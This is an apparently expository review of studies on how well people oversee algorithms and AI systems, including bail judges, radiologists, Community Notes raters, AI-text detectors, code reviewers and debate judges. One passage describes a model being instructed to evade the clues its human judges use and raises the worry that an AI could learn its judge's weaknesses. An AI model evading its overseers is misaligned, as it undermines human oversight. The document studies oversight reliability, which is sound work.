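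How often people rate notes also affects how much influence they have. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* that about 20% of raters supply 80% of the ratings and that the most active 10% are the most polarised. When they reran the algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 public notes (3%) lost their status. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of this change is due to who those raters are and how much to having less data.

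### Accurate notes, low coverage

The notes appear to be accurate. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines correct. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the team behind the system, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain that people who usually disagree tend to agree only on very accurate notes.

But the system misses many misleading posts, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how many it catches. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm, says its designers prioritized keeping bad notes out over publishing every good one. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Before the 2026 US midterms, the monitoring company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election posts it examined, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study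 says* (2026). Meta, which runs a similar system, reports 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, but *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) points out that these totals show little about whether the notes work.

The algorithm also can't distinguish a dispute over values from a factual error that one side shares. In June 2026 a false rumour spread that the Los Angeles mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. DiResta (2026) reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of the fifty notes people wrote to correct it appeared, because raters could not agree on verifiable facts. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes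 and concluded that this weakness results from the algorithm's design.

X has changed Community Notes several times since 2025. In May 2025 it stopped suspiciously correlated ratings from helping a note become public, according to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025). In July it allowed AI systems to write notes, which human raters still judge. By early 2026 AI wrote about 23% of the notes rated helpful, according to Indicator. Late in 2025 X also added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

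Laprevotte suggests comparing a note's ratings with those of notes X has already published, using eight measures of support and opposition from both camps. The note would be published once its ratings were at least as strong on these measures as those of several published notes. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 that X had not published. Raters sampled from the wider population found these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published.

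## Who improves on an algorithm's recommendation by overriding it?

Most of the judges described so far made up their own minds about a mammogram, a forecast or a post. Someone who oversees an AI system often starts from the system's recommendation and has to decide when to override it. Overriding helps only if the person is right more often than the system in the cases where the two disagree, so someone with good overall accuracy can still do harm by overriding.

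### Bail judges and a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two algorithmic scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of failing to appear in court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else.

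Judges could ignore the recommendation. Of the defendants the algorithm would have released, 12% stayed in jail, some because they could not pay the bail the judge had set. Of those it would have detained, 54% went free. In all, the judges overrode 18% of recommendations.

The law in this city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Conflicts of values therefore matter less here than in content moderation. Judges work in shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random.

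### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it does, which is a difference in threshold, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the second involves skill at prediction. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu needed a detailed model to separate skill from threshold in radiologists, but Angelova and colleagues avoid the need for one by holding the release rate fixed. They compare a judge who releases 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however strict or lenient she is, so a higher rate means her ranking is worse.

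The selective-labels problem returns here, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge kept in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimate the missing outcomes in three steps:

- They take all defendants at or below a given risk score. Because assignment is nearly random, every judge sees a similar mix of these people. A judge who released all of them would reveal the misconduct rate of the whole group.
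- Few judges release everyone, but many come close. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, fit a straight line and extend it to 100%.
- They repeat this for a series of score cut-offs, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges actually used.

The line reaches 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, who make up 84.5% of the total. It reaches 14.7% for all defendants, which is also the misconduct rate to expect from releasing any share of them at random.

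### How the 62 judges did

When the algorithm released the same share of defendants as each judge, the misconduct rate among defendants released by the judges was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than among those released by the algorithm. If 845 of 1,000 defendants are released, there would be about 117 cases of misconduct if the algorithm chose whom to release, about 124 if the choice were random, and about 137 if the choice were made by a judge 2.4 points worse than the algorithm.

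Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of all the judges did worse than random release. A judge can do worse than random release without falling far behind the algorithm, because at this release rate the algorithm itself beats random release by less than one point. Judges who beat the algorithm on misconduct also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike than the algorithm did.

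These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. In the journal abstract, they again put the two groups at 90% and 10%, and they describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

### What the better judges did differently

The researchers split the 62 judges into a high-skill group and a low-skill group. The high-skill group included every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so a judge who was probably somewhat worse could still qualify. Misconduct rates were 1.5 points below the algorithm's in the high-skill group and 3.5 points above in the low-skill group. Since the overall average was 2.4 points above the algorithm's, these figures imply that the high-skill group handled a little over a fifth of the cases. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers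 sorted the judges by the same outcomes they used to compare the groups.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores, ages and criminal records. Years of experience, gender, race, party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this could be luck, because if none of the eight traits tested mattered, there would still be roughly a one in three chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. With only 62 judges, the study could also have missed modest effects of the other traits.

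Angelova and colleagues then trained a separate model for each group to imitate its release decisions from the information the algorithm uses. The two models performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The researchers conclude that the groups differ in how they use private information, meaning anything the judge knows that the algorithm does not.

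Low-skill judges were more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which do predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

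However, these details explain only a small part of the gap. When the researchers added the private information in the written reports to their imitation of the low-skill judges, the imitation accounted for 1.0 of the 3.5 points, up from 0.7. For the high-skill judges, it accounted for almost none of the advantage. Yet the judges usually decided from these reports before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so they had few other sources of information. The high-skill judges may have noticed something in the reports that the researchers' coding left out, but nobody has identified it.

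Another possibility is that the good judges changed defendants' behaviour as well as predicting it. They were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision prevents misconduct, judges who order it more often will have lower misconduct rates even if they are no better at predicting who is dangerous.

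Low-skill judges also appeared to react more to vivid cases. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a killing or another violent felony while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The drop is occasion noise with an identifiable cause, since such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant and usually another judge had released the person. However, each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

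### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had not used random assignment and had allowed for anything from all the people in jail behaving well to all of them offending, the share of judges worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of their method extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the best and worst cases beyond that point. With this version, the share is still at least 87%.

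The claim about random release is weaker. Among the 83% of defendants who were released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%. For the rate among all defendants to be 14.7%, the detained defendants would have needed a misconduct rate of only about 9%, which would mean that judges detained safer people than they released. This is conceivable, because money bail keeps people in jail for being poor. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes nearly six points for the detained because they are a small share of defendants, so they may have been as dangerous as those released, or more so. The 69% is correspondingly imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. The average shortfall against the algorithm is much more certain, at nearly five times its standard error.

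Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only violent arrests, which suggests that the judges who look unskilled were not simply concentrating on violent crime and accepting missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% did worse in every subgroup of defendants they tried, whether grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of charge.

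Whether any judges beat the algorithm is less certain than the abstract suggests. The estimated share who do is 10%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 22%. The main method also assumes that judges' true performance follows a bell curve, so it will always find some share who beat the algorithm, however small. A more flexible method gives 8%. Against a better algorithm that the researchers built from the same inputs, the share falls to 5%.

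There is stronger evidence that the judges differ from one another in a lasting way. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers estimated performance separately in the first and second half of each judge's cases. Compared with judges predicted from the first half to equal the algorithm, judges predicted to be one point worse than it were on average 0.69 points worse in the second half (standard error 0.27).

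Identifying the judges who are better than the algorithm is harder. If judges' true performance follows a bell curve, with an average 2.4 points worse than the algorithm and a tenth of judges better than it, the standard deviation is 1.9 points. A judge with an average caseload released about 500 people, and luck alone would shift that judge's misconduct rate by about 1.6 points. The reliability of measured performance is therefore a little under 0.6 after more than three years of decisions. Angelova and colleagues say that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show how well that judge performed, so the city could not simply have let the best six override the algorithm and made the others follow it.

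### Who gains from AI advice?

The bail judges saw the algorithm's recommendation before deciding, so their performance includes any help it gave them. Judges do respond to such recommendations. In Angelova and colleagues' data, release rates drop by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

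To find out who benefits from such advice, researchers need to observe the same people with and without it. One team did this with 140 radiologists looking for 15 kinds of abnormality in chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some cases alone and some with an AI system's predictions, and gave the probability of each abnormality on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured error as the distance between these probabilities and the reference answers. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points across radiologists.

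The effect of AI help on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Some of that range is due to chance. After shrinkage to adjust for this, the half who gained most improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36. These nearly cancel out, so a reader who saw only the average over all radiologists could conclude that the AI made little difference to anyone.

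Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would gain. Those expected to benefit more, based on these traits, improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09.

The researchers found no significant relationship between readers' unaided error and their improvement with AI across the 15 abnormalities as a whole, so the results do not support giving AI help to a hospital's weakest readers in the belief that they will gain most. This analysis measured unaided error on one set of cases and improvement on another. When the researchers used the same cases for both, each extra point of error seemed to bring an extra 0.36 points of benefit, but regression to the mean would produce such a link even without AI.

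The AI's accuracy was a better guide, since radiologists gained more where its predictions were closer to the truth. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI also tended to be more accurate with it. So a hospital that wants the most accurate AI-assisted readings can still choose its best unaided readers, even though the AI may help others more.

### When the AI starts to fail

If an AI system is usually right, a person can look like a competent overseer just by agreeing with it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested which physicians would catch a malfunction. They had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with recommendations from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had set its recommendations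 by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, but they would have been right 90% of the time if they had never overridden the AI. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they averaged 58%. Because there were only two possible answers, a physician's score in that block is the share of the AI's recommendations that the physician rejected.

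The standard deviation across physicians rose from 11.5 points in the first block to 25.3 in the last. With ten recordings per block, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points in the first block, so there is no sign that some physicians were better than others there. In the last block, luck doesn't explain most of the spread, and the standard deviation after removing luck is about 21 points. This calculation slightly overstates the role of luck because all the physicians heard the same recordings, but the contrast between the blocks is large. So a hospital that tested its staff with a well-functioning AI would have learned almost nothing about who would resist a broken one.

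These differences may come mainly from how willing physicians were to contradict a system they had been told to trust, rather than from medical skill. In signal detection terms, that would be a difference in threshold. Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a technique meant to keep them from relying on it. Their first answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated, but their final answers did, so some of them must have abandoned correct diagnoses. In the last block, this group rejected 52% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first.

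Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Controlling for work experience and self-rated skill with heart sounds did not change Schlicker and colleagues' results. However, the sample included 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced physicians, too few to rule out a moderate effect of experience. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and picture of each recording, which may have confused some participants or alerted them that something was wrong.

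Experience did seem to help radiologists resist wrong suggestions in an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, which was right on the first ten and wrong on 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Even the most experienced group therefore went wrong on more than half of the bad suggestions, and with 27 radiologists in three groups, one or two unusual people could have shifted a group's figure considerably.

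### Teachers correcting wrong grades

Heart sounds are hard to interpret, which may explain why physicians miss errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, used a task in which the error was easy to check. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a checklist that marked each of five answers as right or wrong, along with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong, since some teachers saw four correct answers, worth 8 points, and others saw one, worth 2. The researchers told each teacher at random that the grade came from a colleague or from an algorithm, and asked what grade the work deserved.

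When the proposed grade was three points too low and teachers thought a colleague had proposed it, their own grades were on average 1.4 points from the correct one. They left nearly half the error uncorrected, even though the answers were marked. After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22%, larger if they thought an algorithm had proposed the grade. When the proposed grade was too high, the average gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points, and who they thought had proposed it made no significant difference. So the supposed source mattered less than teachers' reluctance to depart from a proposed grade at all.

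Deference to harsh algorithmic grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities or rated themselves good with technology. In each of these groups the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.4 to 0.6 points, while in the contrasting groups, such as older or less technically confident teachers, the effect was not distinguishable from zero. An organisation that picks its most computer-literate staff to supervise an AI system might therefore be picking the more deferential ones. But Goulas and colleagues advise caution because some of the differences between the groups are uncertain.

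The experiment can't show how much individual teachers differ in skill. An average gap of 1.4 points could mean that everyone corrected about half of the error, or that half of the teachers corrected it fully and the rest didn't correct it at all. Each teacher graded only one exercise after the random assignment, so we also don't know whether those who missed the error would miss the next one.

### Face recognition and the trouble with agreement

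When police use facial recognition, software typically proposes a match and a person reviews it. People differ widely in how well they recognise faces, and the best are known as super-recognisers. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*, examined whether this ability is related to how people and algorithms judge the similarity of faces. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), they gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared people's judgements of similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems.

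Roddel (2026), in *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, reports that people who scored higher on the test agreed with the algorithms at least 15% more often, with the size of the increase depending on the system. Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and this pattern varied between systems.

Dobolyi told CU Boulder Today that organisations need to measure how well a person does the task, just as they would measure an AI model. This is sensible, but the study does not show that super-recognisers would catch more false matches. If an algorithm is usually right, skilled people will agree with it more often simply because they are usually right too. A reviewer's value depends on what they do when the algorithm is wrong.

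A reviewer can do well on an ordinary test of face recognition without improving on an algorithm's verdicts. Suppose that an algorithm misjudges five of 100 pairs of faces. A reviewer who is right about 95 pairs but wrong about the same five will approve every one of the algorithm's mistakes. Another reviewer, who is right about 90 pairs, recognises three of the five mistakes but wrongly rejects eight correct verdicts, so giving him the final say would increase the number of errors from five to ten. To find out whether super-recognisers are any better than these two, researchers would have to show them a mix of matches that the algorithm got right and matches it got wrong, then count both correct and mistaken overrides.

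## How much do people differ in finding faults in what AI models write and do?

The teachers, physicians and bail judges in those experiments reacted to something short, such as a grade or a risk score. People who oversee language models usually read something longer, such as an article, a software patch or a research plan, and the fault could be anywhere in it. Researchers have tested many people on such tasks but mostly publish averages. The most detailed figures on individuals come from the related task of telling whether an AI wrote a text.

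### Recognising AI-written articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to label 300 non-fiction articles as written by a person or by an AI. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and an AI model wrote a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. The freelancers read the articles in batches of 60 and explained every decision, but nobody told them which answers were wrong.

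Five people read the first batch of articles. Four of them either did not use AI models or did not use them for writing. These four caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and made two mistakes in 60 articles. The averages for all five, a catch rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of about 42%, do not show that one reader was excellent.

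To find more people like the fifth reader, Russell and colleagues then recruited ten frequent AI users with a background in writing or editing and tested each on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five recruits got at least four right and went on to the rest of the batch, where four of them reached the required 90%. These four and the original high scorer became the "experts" who read the remaining 240 articles. Each cell in the table gives the catch rate, then the false-alarm rate.

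| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, disguised | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97%, 3% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 97%, 7% | 90%, 23% | 97%, 7% |
| 2 | 97%, 0% | 80%, 30% | 87%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 87%, 10% | 88%, 12% |
| 3 | 87%, 7% | 100%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 17%, 0% | 0%, 3% | 59%, 2% |
| 4 | 90%, 7% | 97%, 13% | 100%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 97%, 6% |
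| 5 | 93%, 0% | 93%, 7% | 93%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 93%, 0% | 93%, 1% |
| Majority | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 97%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 99%, 0% |

The experts' scores on the first batch are slightly inflated, because the researchers used that batch to choose them. But most of them did just as well on the four new batches, so luck can't explain their lead. It is less clear how common such people are. The paper's title suggests that frequent use of ChatGPT is enough, but six of the ten recruits did not qualify. A few of the six may have been unlucky, since someone who is right about 80% of articles has roughly a one in four chance of failing a five-article test.

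The majority vote of the five experts was wrong about one article in 300, an AI article that most of them labeled human. If the experts made their mistakes independently of one another, the rates in the table would produce between one and two wrong majorities, which is close to this result. The experts did rely on different clues. Reader 1 noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, reader 4 looked at how an article flowed, and reader 5 looked at whether the quotations sounded natural. Across all their explanations, word choice came up most often (53%), followed by sentence structure (36%), grammar (25%) and originality (24%). The unskilled readers also looked at vocabulary but took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words the models overused.

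Reader 3 caught 93% of the AI articles in the first three batches but only 8% in the last two, which used o1-Pro. That model wrote with contractions and slang, which reader 3 took as signs of a human author. A company that had tested its reviewers on GPT-4o and Claude would have ranked reader 3 among its best, and would have noticed the drop only if it tested them again when the new model arrived.

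For the last batch, Russell and colleagues had also paid the experts to list the clues they used, and given o1-Pro the list with instructions to avoid them. The other four readers still caught 93% of the articles on average. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that an AI system will learn its judge's weaknesses, but o1-Pro had only written instructions. A system trained against these readers for thousands of rounds would be a much harder test.

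Developers have since replaced all three models. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports a small test on newer text. One reader judged whether each of 120 research paper introductions, some of them by Claude, was written by AI, and was right about 108. The reader mistook six AI texts for human writing and six human texts for AI writing. Because only one person took the test, it doesn't show how many others could do as well.

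Most groups do far worse. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, a d-prime of about 0.5. It also lists surgeons and psychotherapists who could not tell the difference at all. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated news by six AI models as no more likely to be machine-written than news by people. These are group results, and a poor group average can hide a very good reader, as it did among Russell and colleagues' first five readers.

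Russell and colleagues' experiment is relevant to oversight because it shows that people with similar jobs can differ enormously in how well they judge AI output, and that familiarity with one model's habits may not carry over to the next. But it did not measure how well people find errors, including factual ones. Spotting an overused word doesn't tell a reader whether the sentence is true, and an overseer usually already knows that an AI wrote the text.

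### Reviewing code

Code review is closer to what overseers do, because a reviewer has to find a specific fault. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the 30 differed partly in how readily they flagged anything suspicious.

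Seven faults are too few to measure an individual's skill well. If the developers had differed as much as the 200 reviewers in the earlier example, a test with seven faults would have had a reliability of only 0.23. Experience could then have mattered quite a lot without showing up clearly in the scores. In a later online experiment with 146 participants, most of them developers, those who often reviewed code and thought about security while programming did better at finding a subtler kind of vulnerability. Many still missed it after the researchers prompted them to look again, particularly when the code did not suggest a familiar type of attack.

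AI models did not write the code in either of those experiments. Recent research on AI-written code has often been about what people prefer or how much they rely on the AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities with two proposed fixes for each. AI models had written both fixes, which compiled and passed the relevant tests. After participants had chosen one, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one fix and an AI the other, and let them change their minds.

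Most participants ignored the label, but some switched to the fix labeled as human, and a few admitted that they distrusted AI. The code hadn't changed, so the switches reflect prejudice rather than skill at finding flaws. The Greek teachers showed the opposite tendency, sticking more closely to a harsh grade when they thought an algorithm had proposed it. A manager therefore can't assume that reviewers will be too trusting of AI, or too suspicious. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show how often participants catch faults.

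Other experiments did use faulty AI output. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-generated code, and the researchers sometimes inserted small bugs in it, such as a wrong operator or number. Nearly 90% of the 2,636 sessions ended successfully, but that figure covers whole sessions, so it doesn't measure what share of the bugs students caught. Students also averaged fewer than three sessions each, which is too few to rank them by skill.

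*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Serafini and colleagues gave 76 people a version of ChatGPT that recommended MD5, an insecure algorithm for scrambling data. Participants relied on it too much, and neither warnings nor changes to the prompts solved the problem. In another experiment, by Perry and colleagues, people who used an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but thought it was more secure. These group-level findings show that reviewers can't be counted on to notice bad advice, but they don't show whether a minority noticed it every time.

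### Physicians grading medical answers

HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. To check its automated grader, OpenAI had physicians decide whether AI answers met particular criteria, such as when to send someone to an emergency department. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used the physicians' public grades to work out where disagreement comes from. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They passed 77% of answers overall, so they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.38.

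Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to which physician gave the grade, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to neither. Single yes-or-no verdicts vary so much that even large differences between judges account for little of the total. Among the 200 reviewers in the earlier example, whose true catch rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of reviewer would explain only about 4% of the variation in single verdicts. In HealthBench, 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 points in the physicians' pass rates. If all the physicians had graded the same answers, about two thirds of the physicians would have passed between 69% and 82% of the answers.

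These are differences in leniency, or level noise. They are quite stable. With an average of 327 verdicts per physician, leniency scores have a reliability of about 0.9. But they explain little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual records, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to pattern noise (physicians respond differently to particular cases) and occasion noise (they change their minds from day to day). This overestimates the noise, because their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The rate at which two physicians disagree on the same case gives a rough correction. A disagreement rate of 22% corresponds to a variance of 0.11, or about 60% of the total variance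 of 0.18. Differences in leniency, with a variance of 0.0043, account for about 4% of that 0.11. The paper's main conclusion therefore still holds, and adjusting for strict and lenient graders would help very little.

Physicians might disagree less if they had better information. Their odds of disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous question as when nothing was uncertain. There was no such increase in cases where medicine itself has no clear answer. Physicians also did not disagree less when they graded cases in their own specialty, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

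HealthBench can't be used to determine which physicians are right, because the only standard for their grades is other physicians' opinions. A lenient grader might be the most accurate one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but that doesn't show whether the model's grades were right either.

### Choosing between safety research proposals

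AI safety researchers may soon have to judge large amounts of research planned by AI systems, and here too nobody has correct answers to check their judgments against. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

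When the researchers had worked alone, their preferences between two proposals matched those of others 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement. Afterwards, a researcher's preferences matched those of the two colleagues in the other pair 49% of the time. But Baig and colleagues found that agreement was 68% in cases where the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. Strong confidence before the discussion predicted agreement much less well (59%).

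The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counts as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. For many pairs, they had to compare scores from different people because no single researcher outside the original discussion had rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%.

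The 77% measures how often researchers agreed with each other, not how often they were right. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that researchers err independently. Two people who are each right 87% of the time will then agree on 77% of pairs, because they are both right on about 75% and both wrong on about 2%. By the same reasoning, the initial agreement of 53% would mean that each researcher was right about 62% of the time. But researchers who share a mistaken belief can often agree on the wrong answer.

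The agreement may be lower on new proposals, because Baig and colleagues tested their filters on the same scores from which they calculated it. The filters also selected people as well as proposals. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, the top three together supplied 79, and four supplied none. Three confident researchers who gave extreme scores therefore largely define good taste in this benchmark, and nobody knows whether they are better judges than the other seven.

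The recorded discussions help explain why the researchers disagreed. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the causes:

- different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work: 23%
- different views of what makes a proposal valuable: 21%
- one researcher had misread the proposal: 17%
- one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work: 9%
- a confusing proposal, or doubt about whether it had to answer the question that prompted it: 11%
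- other reasons: 19%

About a quarter of the disagreements come from misreading or from not knowing earlier work, which a colleague can correct on the spot. Disagreements about value would remain even between perfect readers. Disagreements about facts may reflect differences in skill, but it could take years of experiments to find out who was right.

### Planted errors in an AI's assessments

Researchers can measure catch rates on this sort of work by planting errors. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI system that scores teaching videos on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan, all with teaching experience, first scored 12 videos without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated how much they agreed with each one. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point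 scale. They excluded eight from the analysis, because the experts had no clear consensus or the video alone did not reveal the error, and counted the other 26 as planted errors. The researchers warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that any scores had been changed.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. That gives a d-prime of 1.13 and a threshold of 0.72. They were about as good at telling right from wrong as B, the least skilled of the three reviewers in the first section, and almost as reluctant to object as C. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They were somewhat better at noticing undeserved praise (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%), although only nine of the planted errors were undeserved praise.

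Experts who missed an error usually did not adopt it. They changed their own score in only 21% of the cases with a planted error. If an organisation collects its reviewers' independent scores, many of the errors they overlook will therefore do no harm. But if it publishes the AI's score unless someone objects, a single reviewer would let through more than half of errors like the planted ones.

Dong and colleagues pooled the 12 experts' catch rates. If every expert had the same true rate of 44%, chance alone would typically spread their individual results on 26 errors from about 28% to 60%, so only a wider range would be evidence of differences in skill. The researchers do report how far each expert's unaided scores were from the group's consensus, with average distances ranging from 0.58 to 1.00 points. This suggests that some experts were more accurate than others, but an expert with unusual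 and correct opinions would also appear inaccurate by this measure.

For example, a biology video wrongly said that cells copy their DNA during the first phase of meiosis, rather than before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they did not know enough biology to judge. The AI flagged the mistake. Choosing the best of these 12 experts, or asking all of them, would not have caught it, because the video needed a biologist to review it.

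### Judging debates between AI systems

Debate is supposed to help judges who lack this kind of knowledge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared it with consultancy, a simpler procedure in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. The experts had information the judges could not see. Judges were significantly more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and they needed less information to decide.

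Human debaters were more skilled than the AI debaters of the time. When debaters were more skilled, judges were more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Because a judge's score depends partly on who is trying to persuade them, judges can be compared fairly only if they face the same debaters.

These results are also averages, as is the 16-point gain in the 2026 debate experiment described earlier. Every judge may have improved by 16 points, or 60% may have improved by 40 points while the others became 20 points worse. If debate helps able judges and misleads weak ones, as Irving and Askell conjecture, we would expect something like the second pattern.

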